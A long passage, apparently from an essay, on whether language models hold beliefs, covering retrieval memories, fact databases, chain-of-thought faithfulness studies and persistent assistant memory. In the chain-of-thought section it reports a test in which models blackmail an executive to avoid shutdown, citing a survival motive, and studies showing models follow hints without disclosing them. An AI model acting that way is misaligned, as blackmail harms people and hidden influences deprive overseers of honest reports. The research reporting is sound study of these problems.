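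In this version, each passage adds its own term to the sum, so its contribution is easy to calculate. But the model never processes two passages together, so it could not infer that the butler is lying if that required combining a note about the trains with another about the buses. Many systems therefore put several passages in the context window at once, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

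The stored text has constituent structure, but the rest of a retrieval system doesn't have to be classical. The search usually compares vectors computed from the question and the passages, and a neural network processes the retrieved passages.

### Stored propositions and a separate solver

Other systems store one proposition per entry. *Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) connected a language model to facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom". Given a sentence about Darwin with his birthplace left blank, the network computes a query at the blank and compares it with a vector for each stored pair of subject and relation. It then averages the vectors of the objects from the best-matching pairs, giving closer matches more weight, and uses the result to fill the blank.

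The United Kingdom has the same vector whether it is the object of a fact about Darwin or the subject of a fact about British cities, so its symbol keeps its identity across roles, as it would in a classical system. Reading from the memory is still soft, because the network can blend objects from several facts. But Verga and colleagues could add facts and overwrite old ones without retraining, and the model could then use the new facts in its answers even when they contradicted its training text.

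*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives part of the processing to a conventional program, a constraint solver. The system queries a language model on whether simple sentences are true and stores each sentence with the model's answer and confidence. The solver then checks the stored answers against constraints, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Each answer and each constraint has a weight, and the solver changes answers to minimise the total weight of the changed answers and the constraints still violated.

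Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to "a swallow is a bird" and 0.6 to "a swallow is a fish" (both numbers are invented). The system represents the conflict as two constraints, "if a bird, then not a fish" and "if a fish, then not a bird", each with a weight of 1.

| Stored answers after revision | Weight of overruled answers | Weight of violated constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
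| Bird and fish | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bird, not fish | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fish, not bird | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver therefore keeps "bird" and rejects "fish". The system can also put revised answers back into the model's context. In one example, the model answered that a swallow has gills, but changed its answer when the context included "a swallow is not a fish".

Kassner and colleagues tested this with 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The model accepted almost all the true statements but also many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom". Its F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, was 69.3, and its answers satisfied 72.5% of the constraints that applied to them. The solver raised F1 to 85.8 and the share of satisfied constraints to 96.0%. Putting stored answers back into the context as well raised F1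 to 86.6.

A person also corrected the wrong answers in the memory, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrections alone could explain, so changing an entry also affected other answers, as changing a belief should.

The consequences were sometimes wrong. For example, the solver changed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat" because of stored answers that rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats. Many weak constraints together outweighed a strong one, so no single stored answer was responsible. Even in a conventional program, then, whether a stored proposition led to a conclusion can be a matter of degree.

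The network could also make mistakes. With the false entry "A poodle is not a mammal" in its context, it answered that a poodle is not a dog. Kassner and colleagues count this as an undesirable change, and it did reduce accuracy. But someone who believed that poodles aren't mammals ought to draw the same conclusion, so the network was using the entry roughly in line with its meaning.

The solver's processing is partly classical. It applies "not" and "or" to sentences in the same way, whatever the sentences are about. But the software replaces each whole sentence with a number before the solver runs, so the solver cannot detect that "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle has a tail" have the same subject. The system connects them earlier, by filling in "poodle" for X in a template such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". The researchers selected most of these templates by hand from an existing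 database.

### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

Deleting a fact from external memory has little effect if the network also learned it in training. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start.

They used a language model to mark facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text. For example, before Napoleon's date of birth, the model inserted a database query containing "Napoleon" and "birth date", followed by the value the database should return. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. They then trained new models on the marked text but left the returned values out of the training objective, so the models were trained to write the query but not to predict the date. When a finished model writes a query, software inserts the value of the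 best match in the database, and the model continues from there.

Their deletion test used 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They deleted the database entries for 5% of this data and compared the system with a model that had never learned about those authors. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the two, and the deletion did not reduce performance on other authors or general facts. NPO, a leading method for removing information from weights, did reduce performance elsewhere. This is good evidence of functional discreteness, although the test removed facts in groups rather than one at a time.

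They also switched the whole database off. The table shows results for a model with 382 million parameters. "Supported claims" is the share of claims in the model's short biographies that a trusted source supported. "Facts completed" is the share of incomplete statements for which the right word was among the first five the model produced.

| Model | Supported claims | Facts completed |
|---|---|---|
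| Ordinary model with the same training text | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Lookup model, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |

The lookup model completed 38.5% of the statements from its weights alone. Some of these answers were probably guesses, since a model could complete "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" with "actor" without knowing anything about him. But Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in the weights. The biographies are weak evidence that the lookup model memorised less, because it did almost as well on them without its database as the ordinary model did. Its lower score on the incomplete statements is better evidence.

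On general language tests, the lookup models did about as well as ordinary ones. But they use extra tokens for queries and are subject to matching errors. The software looks for similar queries as well as identical ones, so after someone deletes Napoleon's birthplace, it might return a similar entry instead of nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a smaller lookup model with a GPT-2 model given four retrieved Wikipedia articles in its context. GPT-2 with retrieval completed more statements (75.8% against 58.7%) but made fewer supported claims in biographies (20.1% against 23.9%). Without retrieval, this GPT-2 scored the same as the publicly available version, which had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the facts are stored.

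A database like this can store that the village hotel is closed, but many beliefs don't fit into a subject, a relation and a value. The butler's claim about the train would need an entry whose value is a whole proposition. Zhao and colleagues leave facts that don't fit this form to future work.

### A lookup table without propositions

A memory can use exact lookup without storing propositions. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At each position in a text, Engram takes the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Princess of Wales", and uses a fixed formula to turn them into addresses in a very large table of vectors learned in training. The network compares the vectors it fetches with its current activations to compute a gate, a number between 0 and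 1, and multiplies the memory's contribution by it. The gate can suppress a vector that doesn't suit the context.

A 27-billion-parameter model with 5.7 billion of its parameters in this table scored 55.9% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9% for a model of the same size without the table. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual questions and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answers are in the supplied text.

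Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model's factual knowledge is in the table, but they also warn that the rest of the network never worked without the table during training. Without it, the network may fail to recognise that "Princess of Wales" refers to Diana, for example, and so fail to use facts about her that are in its other weights. The same caution applies to Zhao's model with its database off. Switching off the whole table also doesn't show what deleting one entry would do.

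An Engram entry is a vector that the system looks up by phrase. Unrelated phrases can share an entry because there are far more possible phrases than addresses. Although the system can find an entry exactly, nobody can read the entry as a belief about Diana.

### Whether these systems are hybrids

The table summarises what is classical in each system.

| System | What it stores | Classical storage | Classical processing |
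|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | vectors | no | no |
| Nearest-neighbour model | activations paired with words | no | no |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | passages | yes | not in the usual version |
| Facts as Experts | facts in three parts | yes | no, it blends the facts it finds |
| BeliefBank | sentences marked true or false | yes | yes, for logic between whole sentences |
| Zhao's lookup models | facts in three parts | yes | only in the form of the query |
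| Engram | vectors found from exact phrases | no | no |

Some of these systems are arguably hybrids because explaining what they do requires both the symbolic store and the neural network. Verga and colleagues describe their model as an interface between symbolic facts and "subsymbolic neural knowledge". If Zhao's model gives a wrong birthplace because its database contains the wrong value, the explanation has to include both that entry and the network that generated the query and wrote the answer. The queries also have some structure, since replacing "Napoleon" with "Darwin" while keeping "birth place" produces a query for the same kind of fact about someone else.

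The objection is that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing how a system thinks, not what it can consult. Looking up Napoleon in an encyclopedia doesn't give a person a classical mind. Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that language-like representations need an architecture, meaning an organised set of components suited to processing them. Adding a file of sentences supplies representations but not those components.

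Piccinini, writing about brains, also describes an alternative to the classical view. A system could have language-like representations and process them with ordinary neural computation, which responds to many features besides grammatical structure. Part of this account doesn't carry over to language models, because Piccinini calls both the representations and the computations nondigital, whereas stored text is digital. But the idea that processing responds to more than structure fits language models well, since repetition alone can make a model more likely to accept a sentence.

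A neural network might still learn to process symbols classically. Millière and Buckner report that networks of the same type as language models have learned to bind variables, using their activations as a kind of addressable memory. In other experiments, such networks used familiar words in familiar structures nearly perfectly but almost always failed on sentences with deeper nesting than any in training. Later work attributed some of these failures to quirks of the tests, so the question is still open.

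"Hybrid" seems a fair description of BeliefBank, where a symbolic program revises the stored answers. For the other systems with classical storage, the term describes how engineers divided the work more than how the systems reason. But propositional modularity doesn't require classical processing, and a neural reader could still use stored entries separately.

Having the model look entries up one at a time would help to show which ones its verdict depends on. Suppose Zhao's database recorded the hotel as closed and the morning train as discontinued, and the network had learned neither fact in training. A model judging the butler's story queries the hotel but not the train, and concludes that he is lying. The query log shows that the model didn't use the train entry, which deleting lines from a context window could not show. The log doesn't prove that the model relied on the hotel entry, since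 it might have reached the same verdict anyway. An experimenter could change the hotel's entry to "open" and run the model again. If it now queried the train and reached the same verdict, the log would show that it had turned to a second ground it had not used before.

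## Written reasoning and its causal role in answers

A query log shows what a model looked up but not how it got from there to an answer. Many models now write out those steps too. Before judging the butler, for example, a model might write "The hotel is closed, so he can't have slept there." Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Companies train some models, called reasoning models, to write a lot of it before they answer.

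If these sentences led to the verdict, a reader could see which propositions the model had used. But the model might have reached the same verdict without writing anything. It might also have needed the extra text but not its meaning, in which case a row of dots would have worked as well. Or the sentences might have contributed to the verdict but omitted something else that influenced it, such as a remark by Clouseau's superior that the butler looks guilty.

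### How a written step works

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces "3, 3, 4, 1". For the third number, the network might give "4" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1. If the software picks "4", the network processes that token from the first layer up, and it needs only this "4" and the next swap to work out the next position. The text now contains one definite position for the third swap, although the saved activations may still hold traces of the alternative.

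Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the loop from output back to input as:

f⁰(x) = x  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

Here x is the input, f gives the next token for any text, and the dot adds that token to the end. In a single pass, a 48-layer network applies 48 layers of processing whether there are four swaps or four thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal asked how much the loop adds to what a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can compute. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens.

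| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | at most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a large network of one-way streets |
| About n | every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

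A finite-state machine reads its input one item at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The cup game needs five states, one for each cup. If standard but unproven conjectures about computation are right, no transformer can play it in a single pass for every number of swaps, but one that writes down each position can. The last two rows also assume slightly idealised networks.

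These results show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They also concern inputs of any length, but a real model may well be able to follow as few as four swaps without writing anything. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the proofs typically use the generated tokens to record the simulated machine's state and the contents of its memory.

### Whether the answer needs the text

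Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much a 175-billion-parameter assistant model relied on its reasoning, which was usually three to six sentences long. They cut the reasoning short at different points and had the model answer immediately. In a separate test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue.

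In one algebra question, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the 24% figure, so the model had followed its written step instead of checking it.

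The table shows results for four of the eight question sets. A score of 0.44 means roughly that the answer differed from the original 44% of the time, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
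| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's written reasoning had little effect on its answers to the easy science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often determined the answer but barely improved accuracy. Larger and more capable models generally relied less on their reasoning on the same tasks, presumably because they could do more in a single pass. Whether a problem needs written steps therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and current models could probably answer many of these questions without writing anything.

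The same seems to hold for newer models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a graded version of the cutting test:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

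Here q is the question, a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the steps of the reasoning. If the answer's probability is 0.9 after the full reasoning and 0.3 after only the first two steps, then s₃ is log 3, or about 1.1. Something from the third step onwards raised the probability, but s₃ does not show which step did.

### Which sentences change the outcome

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested individual sentences by generating the rest of the reasoning many times. They ran the model 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, and compared the answers:

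importance = Σₐ p′(a) log[p′(a)/p(a)]

p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original sentence and p′(a) is its probability with a different one. In a made-up case with two possible answers, a sentence that changes their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 has an importance of 0.22. A sentence that changes nothing scores zero. Both groups of runs start from identical text, so the network was in the same state when they diverged.

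The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem asked how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 becomes 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The model first pursued 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer declined. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, it started converting the number to decimal instead, and that chance rose sharply.

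Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally had higher importance than calculations or recalled facts. But a step can have low importance and still be necessary, if the model would write something equivalent anyway. For example, once the model had decided to convert the number to decimal, it would probably do the arithmetic even if the researchers removed one line of it. When they instead stopped the model's reasoning and made it answer, calculations had the largest effect.

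Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence and measured the change in later ones, to see which sentences influenced which. In the binary problem, this linked the decision to recheck "20" to the later discovery of a discrepancy and then to its explanation. The results agreed only loosely with those from rerunning the model (average correlation 0.20). The researchers also note that their methods don't fully handle answers with several sufficient causes.

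Models can repeat the meaning of a removed sentence later in their reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until nothing with a similar meaning appeared anywhere in the rest of the reasoning, and counted the attempts this took. They applied the method to a test scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The models' reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

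Across four models, sentences like this, which a reader would take as the motive, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. The stated motive may have played no causal role, like Alice's desire to send e-mail. However, the prompt still described the threatened shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat itself had little influence.

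Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model could have written itself at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. Lanham's experiments with inserted mistakes may therefore have underestimated how much the model relied on its reasoning, because a model may disregard a sentence that doesn't fit what came before.

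### Whether the meaning does the work

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not improve on any of the tasks, so the extra tokens alone did not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning left accuracy about the same. Both results suggest that the model in that study relied on the meaning of the reasoning.

Later models get some benefit from meaningless text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with filler between the question and the answer. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On another two-step task, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which is consistent with the network using the extra tokens to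 work on the question.

Unlike written steps, dots can't carry the ball's position back to the first layer, because they are the same whatever the network has worked out. They only give the network more activations to calculate with in parallel. Training a network to use filler may also be difficult. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that when the training data mixed filler with steps adapted to each problem, filler gave no improvement on the longer problems.

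In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge to the idea that meaning matters. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved each maze. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h is the number of steps from there to the goal, ignoring walls. A program could check every operation in the record, which is impossible for ordinary English reasoning.

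They then shuffled the search records, so that each maze had its correct path but the search record of an unrelated maze. In the table, "valid" is the share of correctly solved mazes for which the model's own search record contained no errors. They tested the models on the same kind of maze used in training.

| Training data | Mazes without loops: solved | Valid | Mazes with loops: solved | Valid |
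|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Path and correct search | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Path and search of another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant searches did slightly better on mazes without loops and much better on mazes with loops. The model trained on correct searches then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. This raised the share of looped mazes it solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

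These results show that training on correct reasoning isn't necessary for good performance, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning before it was correct. But the test of validity is strict, because one wrong operation invalidates a record that may be thousands of tokens long. The mazes also had a fixed size, so Merrill and Sabharwal's results don't imply that solving them required written steps. The irrelevant searches may have worked like filler. The experiment also doesn't show that a model with correct reasoning ignores it. The model that worked out the Huhulians' TVs from the wrong percentage plainly didn't ignore what it had written. *RFEval* (2026) likewise reports cases, which it calls "faithfully wrong", where a model followed inserted false reasoning to a wrong answer.

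*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens from the text a person reads in them. On this view, the tokens carry the state of a calculation from one step to the next, and their English meaning may be a poor guide to that state. In the game with the cups, a network could write "Q" for the fourth cup and still track the ball correctly. Lanham's rewording test gives some reason to think ordinary models don't use private codes like this, but it doesn't rule them out for models trained differently.

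### What the written reasoning leaves out

To test for omissions in written reasoning, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

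Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. A separate procedure searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to three other models. The table leaves out a sixth hint, which only reordered the answers.

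| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the other procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models had disclosed 69.7% of the influential hints, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models didn't consistently disclose more. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference.

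The disagreement over the professor shows how much the definition of disclosure matters, because a search for words counts any mention of him, even if the model doesn't report that it followed him. Some omissions may also not be failures of disclosure, because the model may have switched to the hinted answer for another reason. Even so, the results don't support the idea that written reasoning reports everything that influenced an answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues more often than earlier models but cautions that this doesn't make them highly faithful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had fallen, meaning that observers were less able to detect its behaviour from its reasoning.

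A hint that the model doesn't mention might influence the answer without affecting the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. But such a hint can also work through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 cases in which a model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They copied the model's reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt that didn't contain the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

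The hint had apparently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Models given a hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Here the written sentences helped cause the answer, but they left out why the model wrote them rather than others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

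Correct answers don't guarantee faithful reasoning either. *RFEval* found no clear relationship between correctness and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent relationship, but found that models tended to be less certain of answers that depended on steps outside their proper support.

### Reasoning without writing

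A network can feed its results back without writing them down. Coconut, a method from 2024, uses the network's final activations directly as the next input instead of choosing a word. Other designs pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares such methods with written steps. In the game with the cups, a vector could represent a mixture of the third and fourth positions, while a written token has to be one or the other. Written steps are therefore discrete partly because the network has to choose a token. Merrill and Sabharwal show why feeding results back helps, but not that those results have to be words.

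Ordinary models also do some reasoning within a single pass, without writing it out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments on the company's Claude models. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8" without writing "spider". The researchers found a pattern of activations for "spider" partway through the network. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

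The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how they found such patterns. For each layer, they measured how small changes in its activations affect the final layer, now and at later tokens, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J, which they used to turn activations h into a score for every word:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

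W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, and norm rescales the numbers first. The highest-scoring words are those the activations generally make the model more likely to say, even if it doesn't say them this time.

Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four answers drew on the same representation. When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and could find facts in passages, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

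But the lens finds only single words. "Spider" alone doesn't express the claim that the animal that spins webs is a spider, just as "kill" and "humans" in Chalmers's example don't settle what the system represents about them. The same information can also exist elsewhere in the network. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Its knowledge of the language seems to have had more than one vehicle, only one of which the researchers changed.

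Silent reasoning is also less dependable than written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine separately learned facts only when they reasoned in writing. A language model doesn't need to write every intermediate result, but writing lets it solve problems that it can't solve silently.

### Which steps meet the requirements for belief

Propositional modularity does not require a believer to report every influence on what it thinks. Clouseau can infer from the hotel being closed that the butler is lying, without noticing that his dislike of the man made him readier to think so. Similarly, a written step can be a belief that led to the answer even if an undisclosed hint also influenced the answer.

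A reasoning step is interpretable only if it influences the model in the way its meaning suggests. The wrong percentage for the Huhulians met this requirement because the model used it in later calculations. Filler doesn't meet it, and neither do searches of unrelated mazes, even if the model solves more mazes after writing them. The sentences about survival are readable, but they mislead readers about what led to blackmail.

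Causal separability is easiest to establish when the model can't solve the problem without writing. With thousands of swaps, a model that tracks the ball in writing has to get each new position from the last one it wrote. If someone changes a "4" to a "2" and the later positions change accordingly, the model was using that step. A problem can require some written steps without requiring a particular sentence. The binary problem, for example, can be solved by converting to decimal, or by counting four digits for each 6 and dropping the leading zero. A model can also use a step it didn't need, as the logic questions suggest, so necessity is good evidence of use, but use doesn't require it.

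Functional discreteness is harder to judge. An experimenter can delete one written step, but the model may write it again. This need not count against discreteness, since Henry could also forget where his keys are and then work it out from what he still remembers. A more serious gap is that these experiments mostly measured the answer and the reasoning that followed, without checking whether unrelated answers stayed the same. In the game with the cups, changing one position should change the later positions, which follow from it, but not what the model says about the weather.

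Not every sentence in a model's reasoning qualifies as an active belief. The best candidates are steps whose results the model needs and can't easily recover another way, such as a ball's position after a long series of swaps. Other steps may qualify too, but they need testing. Even the best candidates last only as long as the reasoning stays in the context window.

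## Persistent memory in assistants and agents as standing belief

Software can save sentences and put them back into a model's context window weeks later. This persistent memory could provide the endurance that Ramsey and colleagues found missing in activation patterns. Philosophers call a belief that someone holds over time, even while not using it, a standing belief. A saved record lasts, but to be a standing belief it must also stay ready to affect what the system concludes and does. Whether it does depends on the software that writes and revises records and chooses which ones the model sees.

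### Agents with a diary in English

Park and colleagues built a simulated village in *Generative Agents* (2023), using the language model behind an early version of ChatGPT to run its inhabitants. Each inhabitant, or agent, has a "memory stream", a list of English sentences, each with the times the software created and last retrieved it. Some sentences come from a description of the character. The software split the pharmacist John Lin's one-paragraph description at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory, including that he thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man. The software adds the other sentences during the simulation, such as the observation "The refrigerator is empty".

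The stream soon becomes too long for the context window, and summarising it worked badly. Asked what she was passionate about, the café worker Isabella gave vague answers about collaboration and cleanliness when the model saw a summary of all her experiences. When it saw only relevant records, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events. The software therefore scores every record:

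score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the record was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new record, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking a crush on a date. Relevance is the similarity between a vector for the record and one for the current situation. The software rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the stream, sums the three, and puts as many of the highest-scoring records in the prompt as will fit.

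Suppose Henry is one of these agents and is looking for his car keys. All the records in this invented stream are true.

| Record | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Similarity | Score | Score if the first record is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car keys are in the refrigerator | 240 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.14 | – |
| Henry is looking for the car keys in the bedroom | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.07 | 2.14 |
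| Henry is worried about being late for his sister's wedding | 3 | 8 | 0.45 | 2.37 | 1.91 |
| Henry ate toast for breakfast | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

If the prompt has room for two records, it includes the ones about the wedding and the bedroom, and Henry keeps searching the bedroom. The record about the refrigerator is the most relevant, but it ranks below the other two because it hasn't been retrieved for ten days.

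The last column shows a problem for functional discreteness. If the context has room for only one record, the wedding record goes in. Deleting the refrigerator record changes the scales, so the bedroom record goes in instead. Deleting a record that was never in the context can therefore change which other record the model acts on. A stream of four records exaggerates this effect, because in a long stream one deletion rarely moves the top or bottom of a scale. But the effect could still matter, since *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this score.

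Agents also write down conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the model the latest 100 records and asks which questions they could answer. It then retrieves records for each question and asks the model for insights and the numbers of the records that support them. One insight was that an agent called Klaus is dedicated to his research, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". When Klaus had only observations to draw on, he chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he met most often, although they only ever saw each other in passing. After reflecting, he chose Maria, who also does research.

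The memory stream also stores plans. At the start of the simulation, Park and colleagues gave the agent Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited others and decorated the café the afternoon before the party, and five agents came at the right time. A comparison run without that intention would show how much the party depended on the record, though it is hard to see where else the party would have come from. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the party as an example in arguing that stored sentences come with the dispositions to act that belief and desire require. Park and colleagues more cautiously compare the agents to animated Disney characters, whose believable behaviour does not imply genuine agency.

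### From the diary to files

In Park's system, a fixed program controls when records are saved and retrieved. *MemGPT* (2023), by Packer, Wooders and colleagues, gave the language model more control over what to write down and when to look something up. The system treats the context window like a computer's fast memory and the records outside it like a disk. The model can call functions that search the outside records or rewrite a short block of notes that stays in the context.

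The project continues under the name Letta, but ordinary files now serve much the same purpose. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory, and has it check that directory before starting a task. At the start of every session, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads instruction files written by the user. It also keeps its own notes, based on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes. Those lines are therefore always in the context, whether or not they are relevant, and the model sees later ones only if it opens the file.

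OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also turn earlier conversations into files on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex does this in the background and may not update the files as soon as a conversation ends. An add-on described in OpenAI's *Chronicle* writes such files from captures of the user's screen, so they can describe things nobody typed.

### What the assistants save, and what deletion leaves

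OpenAI and Anthropic changed how their assistants save memories in 2026, in roughly opposite directions. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 with "saved memories", a list of separate items such as "I'm travelling to Singapore in July". In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that works in the background to build memory from many conversations. Users can read and correct a summary of this memory, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary doesn't include everything the system may draw on. Some users can switch back to the list.

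Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. Since August 2026, it has saved short files by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says users can read, edit or delete each topic. A topic still covers more than one proposition, since a file about someone's job might contain her role, her manager's name and a deadline.

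The two companies' help pages describe several ways to make an assistant stop using something, and most of them leave a copy somewhere.

| Action | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | future answers no longer use that memory | mentions in old chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | the chat is gone | any saved memory created from it |
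| ChatGPT: choose "Don't mention this again" | the subject comes up less | the original source |
| Claude: delete a chat | the chat is gone | memory entries created from it |
| Claude: pause memory | Claude neither uses memory nor adds to it | all existing entries |

OpenAI advises users who want to remove something from ChatGPT's memory completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it. It then advises checking the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps, where the information may also be stored.

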